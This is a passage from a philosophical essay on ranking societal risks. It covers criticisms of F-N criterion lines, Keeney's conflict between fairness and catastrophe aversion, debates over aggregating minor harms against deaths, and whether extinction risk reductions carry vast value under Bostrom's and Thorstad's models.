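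Catastrophe aversion can't justify this result, because Site Y is the one that could kill 1,000 people. Under a strongly catastrophe-averse rule that squares each death toll before multiplying it by its frequency, Site X would score 0.6 and Site Y about 20. Site X fails because it is worse than Site Y in one range, from 41 to 50 deaths.

Evans and Verlander (1997) raise this objection, among others, to criterion lines in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* A site passes or fails only on the point where its curve is highest relative to the line. The ratio of curve to line at that point is 1.25 for Site X and 1 for Site Y. Evans and Verlander call this a minimax rule, which compares options only by their worst feature.

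They regard inconsistency as a more serious fault. If two systems are each just tolerable, the pair should be just tolerable when judged against the sum of their limits. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give a counterexample with the line F(N) = 1/N. One system has accidents that kill 10 people, with a frequency of 0.1 a year, and another has accidents that kill 100, with a frequency of 0.01. Each lies on the line. The limit for the pair is 2/N, which is 0.2 at N = 10, but the pair's combined frequency of accidents killing at least 10 people is 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11, only 55% of the limit. If both systems had accidents 80% more often, each would fail on its own, but the pair would still pass, at 99% of the limit. An operator could therefore get two failing systems to pass by submitting them together.

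Evans and Verlander would replace the line with expected disutility. An official gives each possible death toll a number for how bad it would be, multiplies that number by the toll's frequency and adds up the results. Totals for separate systems then add up properly, which removes the inconsistency. The method still allows catastrophe aversion, since the official can judge 100 deaths to be more than ten times as bad as 10, but the official has to write down the extra weight.

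O'Donnell warns that giving extra weight to deaths in a single disaster could lead to inconsistent decisions if people adopt "salami slicing" tactics. For example, if officials square death tolls, an estate that puts 100 new residents within reach of an explosion scores 10,000. If the developer instead proposes the estate in ten batches of ten people, and each batch is assessed alone, the scores total only 1,000. To prevent this, officials would have to include the people already living there when they assess each batch, and O'Donnell notes that Britain's planning advice at the time did not do this.

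### Why regulators keep such limits

HSE sets limits mainly because weighing costs against benefits puts no upper bound on risk. It considers some dangers unacceptable to society because harm is too likely or the consequences too extreme, "however small the likelihood". HSE also points out that adding up different kinds of harm requires weights that nobody has agreed on, such as how the death of a child compares with that of an elderly person, or a death from cancer with one from a less dreaded cause. An F-N curve avoids some of these choices and lets officials compare industrial accidents with natural disasters. HSE admits that the method has drawbacks but has found it helpful "in the absence of much else".

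These are good reasons to draw the curve, but weaker reasons to judge a site by whether its curve crosses a line. A cap on expected deaths would also set an upper bound. If the cap were 0.05 deaths a year, Site X would pass and Site Y would fail.

HSE itself moved in this direction. In its guidance to inspectors, it explains that research had cast doubt on giving large accidents extra weight in the calculations, and it makes expected deaths the preferred measure. However, HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* still requires judgments about cost to reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

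Those judgments arise because British law requires an operator to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In 2008, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million. The guidance sets the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit at 1 or more for tolerable risks and mentions a suggested maximum of 10 for risks near the limit of tolerability. An operator near that limit might therefore have to spend up to £16.5 million for each death prevented. The ratio depends on the overall level of risk, so it is only a loose form of catastrophe aversion. Unlike the slope of a line, however, it has a ceiling, and anyone can see how much money it adds.

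### Keeney's conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe

It seems fairer to share a risk among many people than to concentrate it on a few, and many people who want to avoid catastrophes also want risks shared fairly. Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that these two preferences conflict if the number of deaths is all that matters.

Two people are enough for the proof. Let u(0), u(1) and u(2) stand for how good an outcome is when nobody, one person or both people die. In one policy, Ann dies for certain and Bob is safe, so its value is u(1). In another, Ann and Bob each face a separate 50% chance of death. There is then a one-in-four chance that both survive, a one-in-two chance that exactly one dies and a one-in-four chance that both die. Somebody who prefers to share the risk holds that

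¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) > u(1).

Subtracting ½u(1) from both sides and doubling gives

½u(0) + ½u(2) > u(1).

The left-hand side is the value of a single coin toss that kills both people or neither. So anyone who prefers the separate risks to one certain death must also prefer "both or neither" to "exactly one". A catastrophe-averse person has the opposite preference, because "both or neither" has the same expected number of deaths but could kill two people instead of one.

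In *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, Linnerooth-Buyer (1993) describes the same conflict using four risks to a group of 1,000 people. Each risk has an expected toll of one death.

| Risk | Who faces it | Chance that nobody dies | Chance of ten or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 1,000, each with a separate chance of 1 in 1,000 | 37% | About 1 in 10 million |
| B | All 1,000: a 10% chance that each of them faces a risk of 1 in 100 | 90% | 5.4% |
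| C | All 1,000: a 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone dies | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| D | Two people, each with a separate chance of 1 in 2 | 25% | None |

Fairness is a reason to prefer A to D, and catastrophe aversion is a reason to prefer A to B and C. Keeney showed that nobody can hold both preferences and also judge every risk by its death toll alone. Spreading the danger over 1,000 people makes a large toll possible, however unlikely, whereas D can never kill more than two.

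The economist Peter Diamond and the philosopher John Broome have suggested avoiding this conclusion by rejecting the assumption that only the number of deaths matters. If one of two people must die, tossing a coin to decide who seems better than simply picking one of them, although exactly one person dies either way. The coin gives each of them a fair chance, which has value in itself. A person's preference for shared risks then doesn't show how they compare one death with two.

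A small calculation shows that the combined view is consistent. Suppose one death counts as −1 and two deaths count as −2.2, which is mildly catastrophe-averse, and a policy that singles somebody out to die counts as a further −0.2.

| Policy | Deaths | Unfairness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss decides which of the two dies | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Separate 50% risks | −1.05 | 0 | −1.05 |
| One coin toss kills both or neither | −1.1 | 0 | −1.1 |
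| Ann dies for certain | −1 | −0.2 | −1.2 |

Separate risks now rank above Ann's certain death, and "exactly one" ranks above "both or neither" when a coin decides who dies. Keeney and Winkler later built a similar distinction into a formal model in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, which treats the fairness of the process, the fairness of the eventual deaths and the number of deaths as separate concerns. *Measuring Equity in Public Risk* also combines measures of both kinds of fairness with the number of deaths.

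Fairness in the final result can count against catastrophe aversion. If both people die or both survive, they end up equally well off, whereas a toss that kills exactly one leaves them unequal. Keeney's theorem therefore doesn't refute catastrophe aversion, but the reply to it doesn't support catastrophe aversion either, so the −2.2 assumed in the table still needs a justification.

Linnerooth-Buyer separates a dislike of large death tolls from a dislike of group lotteries, in which one event determines everyone's fate and no individual has any control. She thinks the second is easier to defend morally as a reason to give deaths in one disaster more weight, because it doesn't imply that a life is worth more when others end at the same time. It conflicts with standard expected-utility theory, which doesn't account for how the odds come about, but she replies that the theory may be the wrong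 test of reasonable preferences.

Her distinction explains why a chemical release might seem worse than car crashes that kill as many people, but it gives no special weight to the number of people affected. A factory that endangers two neighbours without their consent takes away their control just as much as one that endangers 2,000.

### Which reasons survive a full count of the harm

One argument for treating all deaths alike is based on what people would pay to avoid a risk. In risks A and C above, each person has the same 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. If people care only about their own survival, each will pay the same amount to remove either risk, so removing either has the same total value. Giving extra weight to disaster deaths can also mean saving fewer lives. A government that counts each death in a disaster double would rather prevent one expected disaster death than 1.9 deaths in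 separate accidents. Linnerooth-Buyer objects that the willingness-to-pay argument is too narrow, because people also care about how they die and what happens to their families and friends.

The objection is fair, but many of the further harms, such as those from overwhelmed hospitals, can be included directly in the estimate of impact. Suppose a country has 100 beds for severe burns, and 10% of patients die with such a bed and 40% without one. Ten fires months apart that each injured 50 people would kill 50 in all. One fire that injured 500 would kill 10 of the 100 patients who got beds and 160 of the other 400, for a total of 170. The large fire is worse because it would kill 120 more people, and an ordinary count of deaths already includes them. Multiplying the 170 deaths by a further factor for overwhelmed services would count the shortage of beds twice.

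A pandemic's estimated death toll needs correcting upwards if analysts took the death rate from an outbreak in which hospitals had room for everybody. A rate taken from an outbreak that filled the wards already includes the extra deaths caused by full hospitals.

Slow recovery works in much the same way. A town that loses one of its ten doctors will cope, but if it loses all ten at once, it may go without proper care for years. That harm falls on patients who were not in the disaster, so a count of the dead doesn't include it. Primatech's *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria* (2012) makes a similar point about equipment. A plant that loses ten pumps at once may lose more than the price of the pumps because of the effects on the process, and the firm can include that loss in its damage estimate. An official estimating the harm from a disaster can likewise include untreated illness, closed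 schools and lost income.

A sum of individual deaths leaves out the loss of a community. A village's customs, friendships and perhaps its language carry on after one resident dies, but they may end if nearly everyone does. This looks like the best reason for giving deaths in one disaster more weight than the same deaths spread out. But it applies only to disasters that kill most of a group, and a pandemic that kills 1% of a country would leave nearly all its communities intact. Linnerooth-Buyer cites Zeckhauser's argument that people might pay less to prevent a catastrophe than to prevent scattered deaths, because when families and communities die together, fewer people remain to mourn. The deaths would be no less bad for those who died, but anyone who counts bereavement as a harm has to accept that a disaster can cause less of it than the same number of scattered deaths. Extinction is the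 extreme case because it would leave nobody to grieve or recover, and its special loss is the future generations who would never live.

O'Donnell reports two other reasons from the research on public reactions, which found little evidence that people object to multiple deaths as such. A major accident can reveal that a whole industry is more dangerous than anybody thought, and people want governments and businesses to do more when they would be to blame. That warning should raise the estimated likelihood of further accidents at similar plants, but it doesn't make the deaths that have already happened any worse. Blame may justify stricter duties on companies, but it would do so for a small accident as well as a large one.

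It is also unclear what counts as one disaster. Linnerooth-Buyer asks whether 100 deaths in a plane crash are any more of a disaster than 100 deaths from asbestos, which occur years apart and in different places. Her risk B, which she takes from Nichols and Zeckhauser, could describe a new drug that has a 90% chance of being safe and a 10% chance of giving each patient a 1-in-100 risk of cancer. The patients would fall ill separately, but how many did would depend on one unknown fact, whether the drug is safe. A pandemic is similar, since its victims die in different towns over many months. Pandemics hardly qualify for extra weight if the reason for it is that a disaster's victims die in the same place at the same moment. If the reason is that disasters overwhelm services or destroy communities, the weight should depend on how many people need the same help at once, and a bad influenza winter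 can cause a milder version of the same problem.

An analyst who has counted these harms separately may still think a disaster is worse than their sum. The formal arguments don't rule out that view, but the analyst should then state the extra weight as a number. Counting each pandemic death twice would halve the yearly chance at which the pandemic in the example ranks equally with the mild illness, from 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 2,500.

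## Whether many minor harms can outweigh a catastrophe

In the comparison between the pandemic and the mild illness, a week of illness for each of about 21,000 people counts as much as one death. This is an example of full aggregation, the view that harms to different people add up without limit. If a death counts as D and a mild harm as h, then more than D/h mild harms outweigh a death, however small h is. On this view, a rare enough catastrophe will always rank below a frequent nuisance. Some philosophers think no number of fevers can outweigh a death. If they are right, the pandemic might rank first however rare it is.

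### What a disability weight assumes

Health economists apply full aggregation when they use the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), the lost year of healthy life used earlier to measure the two hazards. To set the disability weights used in DALYs, researchers for the Global Burden of Disease Study describe two people with different health conditions and ask members of the public which one is healthier. The more the answers agree, the further apart a statistical model places the two conditions. This gives only relative positions, so the researchers also ask how preventing 1,000 deaths compares with preventing a larger number of lifelong illnesses, and use the answers to place death on the same scale. They don't ask how many weeks of fever are as bad as a death. The figure of 21,000 comes from multiplying a weight by a duration and comparing the result with 20 lost years of life. It would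 be about 174,000 with the lowest weight considered earlier and about 7,800 with the highest.

Someone who thinks fevers matter, but never enough to outweigh a death, cannot express that view as a DALY weight. Any weight above zero makes some number of fevers equal to a death, and a weight of zero would mean that ten million people with a fever suffer no harm. Using DALYs to rank risks is therefore an ethical choice, however carefully researchers measure the weights.

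Officials in Oregon ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, by cost-effectiveness. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, recounts that their 1990 list put capping teeth ahead of treating fatal appendicitis, which caused public outrage. Because the list ranked treatments by what they achieved for the money, it implied that capping enough teeth is worth more than saving a life, though not that a bad tooth is worse than death.

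### The transmitter room and the speed limit

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's best-known example against full aggregation, which Bertram (2006) quotes in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, is about Jones, who has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room. Equipment has fallen on his arm, his hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to take a World Cup match off the air for fifteen minutes. His injury won't get worse if they wait an hour for the match to end. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

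Under full aggregation, the answer depends on the size of the audience. If missing fifteen minutes of football is a millionth as bad for a viewer as an hour of shocks is for Jones, the total harm to a million viewers equals his, and the total harm to a billion is a thousand times as great. Under Scanlon's contractualism, an action must instead be justifiable to each person separately. No viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's, and the viewers can't combine theirs. Bertram, writing during the 2006 tournament, doubted that most people would agree with Scanlon, though he may not have been entirely serious.

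In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) replies that most people already accept deaths in exchange for many small benefits. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year and would inconvenience drivers, yet few people think the country is morally obliged to introduce one. Norcross considers eight differences that might explain why it is acceptable not to have the limit but wrong to sacrifice one person to cure a vast number of headaches, and he rejects them all. One is that the victims of higher speed limits are anonymous, but a governor who bombs a ruined city does no less wrong because he can't know who was still alive there. Another is that many drivers choose to take the risk, but children and people who die from exhaust fumes do not.

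He also argues step by step that enough headaches are worse than a death. Enough headaches are worse than a sprained ankle, he argues, enough sprained ankles are worse than a broken one, and so on through mutilation to death. The conclusion follows if every step holds and "worse than" is transitive (if X is worse than Y, and Y than Z, then X is worse than Z). Anyone who rejects it has to give up transitivity or find a step that fails, where one injury is worse than any number of slightly milder ones. Both options are unattractive, so this argument is harder to answer than his other one.

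The speed limit is weaker evidence. A driver who prefers a higher limit accepts a slightly greater risk of death in return for shorter journeys, so the same person bears the risk and gets the benefit, whereas Jones is left in pain for other people's entertainment. This suggests that people may tolerate road deaths because each individual's risk is small. The explanation doesn't cover pedestrians or the victims of exhaust fumes, so Norcross still has a point about them.

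### Whether the numbers count at all

*Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek 1977) goes much further than Scanlon. Suppose somebody has enough of a drug to save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance, and he would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty. He argues that each person's loss is no greater because others die too, and that nobody suffers the sum of these losses, so he gives that sum no weight. Likewise, he argues that many people's minor headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone.

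If Taurek is right, the number of people affected should not influence how we rank risks, and a pandemic that kills 600,000 people is no worse than one that kills a single person. His view doesn't clearly put severe harms first either. He would find it permissible to save one stranger's arm instead of another stranger's life, because the first stranger could permissibly save his own arm instead of the other's life.

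In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) answers both arguments. He argues that a person may save his own arm at the cost of a stranger's life because the arm is his own, but this does not permit anyone else to make the same choice for him. Taurek must also accept that pains can be summed within one life, since a person can sensibly judge that fifty headaches would be worse for him than one migraine. Fifty similar headaches in fifty people involve about as much suffering, even though no single person feels it all. Parfit also denies that saving the larger group shows unequal concern for people, since more people count for more precisely because each counts for one.

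This defence of counting equal harms is convincing, and it shows that 600,000 deaths are worse than one, but it doesn't show that fevers can outweigh deaths. Parfit leaves room for the view that a vast number of small pains would be a worse outcome than one person's much greater harm, but that this person still has the more urgent claim to help. A risk ranking could follow either the badness of the outcomes or the urgency of the claims, and for mild harms the two might give opposite orders.

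### Limited aggregation

*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) defends a middle position called "Aggregate Relevant Claims", a form of limited aggregation. A person's claim is stronger the more she stands to gain from help and the worse off she would otherwise be. In any given decision, a claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim competing with it, and the claims that count are added together.

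Voorhoeve decides which claims are relevant by asking whether a person could permissibly put her own claim ahead of a stranger's. A person may use her only dose of medicine to avoid paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life, so cases of paraplegia are relevant to a death, and enough of them can outweigh it. She may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. In an online survey he cites, 64% of 532 respondents gave both of these answers, and only 4% gave the pair that full aggregation implies. Most respondents, however, were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list.

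A week of mild illness seems to fail the test as clearly as a headache does. If Hazard B really kills nobody, the deaths from a pandemic outweigh it whether it affects ten million people or ten billion. However, mild illnesses sometimes have serious complications. Voorhoeve uses this point to answer the philosopher Daniel Hausman's objection that limited aggregation would condemn every health system that treats minor ailments. An untreated cold can develop into a life-threatening lung infection, and in a large population this will happen to a few people. Their claims are relevant, which can justify treating colds.

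The period over which one counts the harm may matter too. With a one-in-six chance of catching B each year, a person would spend about 13 weeks of an 80-year life ill with it. It is less obvious that she would have to accept all 13 weeks to save a stranger. Full aggregation avoids this problem because the total is the same whether one counts by the year or by the lifetime.

Limited aggregation also makes it harder to rank a whole list of risks. Voorhoeve considers a case in which a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death and a billion severed fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia, but a finger is irrelevant to a death. If the choice is between preventing the paraplegia and saving the fingers, the fingers come first. If saving the one life is also an option, the fingers stop counting and the paraplegia comes first, even though nobody chooses to save the life. Voorhoeve defends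 this reversal by comparing it to promises, which can rule out some alternatives even for a person who will permissibly do something better than keep the promise. That may be a good answer for a rescuer, but it is less helpful to an official compiling a register, where adding one risk could reverse the order of two others.

Joe Horton argues that this kind of problem poses what he calls a "fatal dilemma" for every form of limited aggregation. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* summarizes the dilemma, and Voorhoeve's figures can illustrate it.

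- Suppose each claim has to be relevant to the strongest claim on the other side. A thousand cases of paraplegia beat one death. Now add two billion lost fingers to the death and three billion lost thumbs to the paraplegia, and assume that a thumb is also irrelevant to a death. The fingers count, because they compete with paraplegia, but the thumbs do not, because they compete with a death. The losing side now wins, although it gained fewer and weaker claims.
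- Suppose instead that each claim has to be relevant to the strongest claim on either side. A billion fingers beat 1,000 cases of paraplegia, and in a separate choice one death beats 500 cases. If the two choices are combined, the death makes the fingers irrelevant, and 1,500 cases of paraplegia beat the death. Two losers have together become the winner.

Hart denies that the problem is a dilemma, let alone a fatal one. Either result would still be awkward for a government, because its ranking of risks could depend on whether it grouped them into one programme or two.

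### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

The arguments so far mostly compare harms that are certain to happen, whereas the pandemic probably won't arrive this year. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge such a risk by each person's prospects beforehand or by the harm people end up suffering.

If the pandemic has a 1% chance of occurring each year, each of the country's 60 million people has a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying in it this year. Since each death would take 20 years of life, each person loses an average of 17.5 hours of healthy life to the pandemic, compared with 1.4 hours to the mild illness. Everyone would choose to remove the pandemic first, but if its yearly chance were below 1 in 1,250, everyone would choose to remove the illness. Judging by prospects gives the same ranking as expected loss here, without adding one person's fever to another's, because each person compares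 their own two risks.

The two methods give different results when the risk is unequal. Suppose the 600,000 deaths would occur among 6 million frail people, each of whom would still lose 20 years. Their individual risk is ten times higher, so if the strongest individual claim decides the ranking, the pandemic stays first until its probability falls to 1 in 12,500. Public health officials face a similar choice when they can either remove a 1-in-100 risk of death for 10,000 people or a 1-in-10,000 risk for 10 million. The second option saves 1,000 lives instead of 100, but the first helps the people in most danger. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that judging by prospects fits common intuitions in many such cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

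Johann Frick, who defends judging by prospects, imagines a virus that threatens a million children. One vaccine would leave them all alive but injured. A second would give each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed, but any child for whom it failed would die. About 1,000 children would almost certainly die with the second vaccine, so judging by outcomes favours the first. Frick favours the second if the injury is bad enough that a 1-in-1,000 risk of death is the better prospect for every child.

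Critics question why it should matter so much whether we know who the victims will be. A third vaccine in Frick's example would certainly fail 1,000 children whom doctors can already identify. Because those children's prospects are terrible, judging by prospects favors the first vaccine over this one, although about as many children would die as with the second. Learning who the victims are would change the choice, whoever they turned out to be. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that judging by prospects cannot explain why the eventual victims of useful but risky activities deserve compensation.

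Judging by outcomes avoids these objections but seems to prohibit too much, including air travel, road building and mass vaccination. In a large population, each of these will almost certainly kill somebody, and no passenger's saved time is comparable with a death. Horton thinks that minimising the strongest individual complaint gives implausible results whichever way contractualists apply it.

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses the same kind of risk to defend full aggregation. He claims that one death is better than five million people each facing a one-in-a-million risk of death, which is reasonable if one counts the five expected deaths. He also claims that it is better for those people to take that risk than for each to have a day-long headache. It follows that one death is better than five million such headaches. Contractualists who judge by prospects can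 resist this conclusion by denying the first claim, because a certain death is a far worse prospect than a tiny risk. Those who judge by outcomes can instead deny the second, because somebody among the five million will almost certainly die.

### How each view ranks the two hazards

The table assumes that B kills nobody and that a week of it has a disability weight of 0.05.

| How one compares the harms | Yearly chance at which A and B tie | The tie if A would kill twice as many |
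|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Prospects, with everyone at equal risk | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Prospects, with 6 million people at risk | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Worst outcome for any one person, multiplied by its probability | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 21,000 |
| Limited aggregation by outcomes, with no discount for probability | None, A is always first | None, A is always first |

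Only the view in the last row puts the pandemic first at any frequency, because it treats a one-in-a-billion chance of a death like a certain one. Voorhoeve confines his argument to decisions under certainty, so he isn't committed to this. If one discounts the deaths by their probability before testing for relevance, the fevers may become relevant, since a person could probably refuse a week of fever that would only spare a stranger a 1-in-1,250 risk of death. The ranking would then depend on the summed harms again.

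The last row also depends on the assumption that nobody dies of the mild illness. If one patient in 10,000 does, B causes 1,000 deaths a year, and limited aggregation then involves comparing deaths with deaths. The pandemic ranks first only if its yearly chance is above 1 in 600, or about 1 in 400 if the fevers also count. The rule that considers only the worst outcome for one person would put the illness first even if the pandemic had a 1% yearly chance and six times the expected death toll, because a death from the illness is certain and a death from the pandemic is not.

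## Risks to everyone, including future generations

The comparisons so far count only people alive when a disaster strikes. For a pandemic that kills 1% of a country, this count covers most of the loss, because the survivors will have children and the population will recover. If a disaster killed everybody, nobody would be born afterwards. Some philosophers think the absence of later generations would be by far the largest part of the loss, and others think it would be no loss at all.

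### Peace, a war that kills 99% and a war that kills everyone

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He expects most people to think the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war, but he believes the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

Counting only deaths supports the common view. In a world of 8 billion people, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and a war that kills everyone kills only 80 million more. But the 80 million survivors of the 99% war could have descendants. Parfit points out that the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If a billion years were one day, 5,000 years of civilisation would last less than half a second.

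He thinks two different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the vast amount of happiness lost. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness but care about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would regret losing the highest achievements, which are probably still to come. The number of people matters much less to the second group, since a civilisation of 100 million might get as far in mathematics as one of 10 billion.

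Parfit's ranking also depends on the survivors recovering. Let q be the chance that they do, and suppose the future is worth so much that the deaths hardly matter by comparison. On average, the 99% war then destroys a share 1 − q of the future's value, and killing the last 1% destroys the remaining q. The second loss is larger than the first if q is above a half. It is nine times as large at q = 0.9 and 99 times as large at q = 0.99. Rendall quotes an estimate that the 100% war would be about a million times worse, but a ratio that high requires recovery to be almost certain. If q is 0.9, a disaster that kills 99% of people accounts for more expected loss than extinction if it is more than ten times as likely.

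During the Cold War, McMahan (1986) weighed nuclear war against Soviet domination and argued that war would be the greater evil for future generations, because their existence is of the utmost importance.

### Bostrom's argument for tiny reductions in risk

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) extends Bostrom's 2002 grid of scope and severity to cover future people. The widest scope is now "pan-generational", meaning all or almost all future generations, and the worst severity is "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. An existential risk is both pan-generational and crushing. It need not kill anyone. For example, a civilisation could survive but never regain its lost technology.

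To measure the loss, Bostrom assumes that the value of lives adds up and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person exists yet. If a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, with lives of about 100 years, the future would hold

10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ lives.

If extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, cutting its probability by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would save 100 million lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as an action certain to save a million people.

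Bostrom calls this the conservative estimate. If future minds ran mostly on computers, he thinks there could be at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, a cut of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10³⁰ lives. (Bostrom's own wording comes to 10²⁰, but the argument works with either.)

He concludes that people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls this rule "maxipok" and offers it as a rule of thumb. He distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Because no option removes all risk of extinction, the worst case always includes it, and people following maximin would live for the present as if extinction were imminent.

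Under maxipok, the pandemic and the mild illness from the earlier example matter only through their effect on humanity's long-term chances. Bostrom accepts something close to this, since he thinks saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its indirect effect on existential risk than through the lives themselves. But nobody knows how to estimate that effect, or even whether it would be good or bad. Maxipok is therefore little help in ranking hazards that humanity would survive.

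### Whether people who would never exist count

In his sum, Bostrom counts a life that never begins as a loss equal to a death. Philosophers who defend neutrality, such as Jan Narveson and Johann Frick, deny that creating happy people makes the world better in the way that helping existing people does. On a strict version of this view, extinction is bad because it kills 8 billion people, and the 10¹⁶ who never live add nothing to the loss. On that version, Parfit's two wars differ only by 80 million deaths.

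Other views count possible people in part. If only the average quality of life matters, future people count only if they would raise the average. On a critical-level view, each life adds value only to the extent that it is better than a fixed standard, so a future full of mediocre lives might add little.

John Broome objects to neutrality on the grounds that if adding a person with a good life is neutral, and adding the same person with an even better life is also neutral, the two additions should be equally good, yet the second is plainly better. Parfit objects with the example of a "Risky Policy" on nuclear energy that could cause a catastrophe in the distant future. The policy would also change who meets whom and has children, so the eventual victims would never have existed without it. If their lives were worth living until the catastrophe, the policy was worse for none of them, but it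 still seems wrong. Parfit concluded that the objection to the policy must rest on the quality and quantity of lives, not on whether it is worse for anyone.

Counting everyone has an equally awkward consequence, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. It implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than billions of people with excellent lives. Parfit looked for a theory that avoids all these problems but admitted he had not found one.

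Some reasons to prevent extinction don't depend on this dispute. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees humanity's future as a shared project that deserves people's loyalty, and suggests that people may owe it to their ancestors to pass on what they inherited. These reasons could justify great efforts to prevent extinction, but they provide no number to multiply by a probability, so they can't support the claim that reducing the risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth a hundred million lives.

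### Why vast value depends on later risk

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, grants Bostrom's ethical assumptions and disputes the arithmetic. He starts from a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, and each carries the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

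At a risk of 20% a century, this is only 4v. At 0.1%, it is 999v.

Now suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. If humanity gets through this century, it has gained v and still has the same future ahead of it, so survival is worth v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The action raises the chance of survival by f × r. Its value is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v,

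and the level of risk cancels out.

| Risk per century | Value of surviving this century | Extra chance of survival from a 10% cut in the risk | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5v | 2 percentage points | 0.1v |
| 2% | 50v | 0.2 points | 0.1v |
| 0.2% | 500v | 0.02 points | 0.1v |

When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut removes more percentage points of risk, but the expected future is also shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Removing all of this century's risk would add only v, the value of one more century. Removing a trillionth of it would add a trillionth of v, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

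Changing the assumptions raises the value of reducing risk, but by much less when the risk is high. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries survived, the 10% cut is worth 0.5v at a risk of 20% per century and 50v at 0.2%. If it grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5v and 49,950v. An action that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would still be worth only five-ninths of v at a risk of 20%. Under all these assumptions, people who think the risk is high should expect less from reducing it than people who think it is low, as Thorstad (2023) also argues in *High risk, low reward*.

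The result changes if the danger is temporary. Thorstad takes the phrase "time of perils" from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that a civilisation might pass through a dangerous period after inventing powerful technology and then become safe. Thorstad's figures for a 10% cut in this century's risk, if that risk is 20% a century until the period ends, are:

| Risk per century afterwards | Perilous period of 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
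|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

Reducing extinction risk now therefore has vast value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk after it is very low. Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low risk once humanity reaches technological maturity. People would live on many planets, so a disaster on one could not kill everyone. Few dangerous technologies would be left to discover, and superintelligent advisers could help people foresee threats.

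Thorstad doubts that risk will fall far enough. Ord estimates the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and the risk from natural causes such as asteroids at 1 in 10,000. Settling other planets would mainly protect against natural risks. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on how this would reduce the risk so sharply.

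Thorstad considers Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument the best one for expecting the dangerous period to end. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come from technology, not consumption, and that safety research can be dangerous too, since a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it. He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the dangerous period.

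These doubts make a sharp fall in risk less likely, but even a small chance of one is enough to change the answer. Suppose somebody gives a 1% chance to the most favourable case in the table and otherwise expects a 20% risk for ever. The cut is then worth 0.01 × 160v + 0.99 × 0.1v, or about 1.7v, and 94% of that comes from the 1% chance. If the later risk in the favourable case were one in ten million a century, humanity would last about a billion years on average, and the same 1% chance would make the cut worth about 1,600v. Thorstad's model shows that the case for vast value depends on a lasting fall in risk. To defeat that case, he would need to show that such a fall is extremely unlikely, which is harder than showing that the arguments for it are weak.

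### Corrections for later risks and smaller populations

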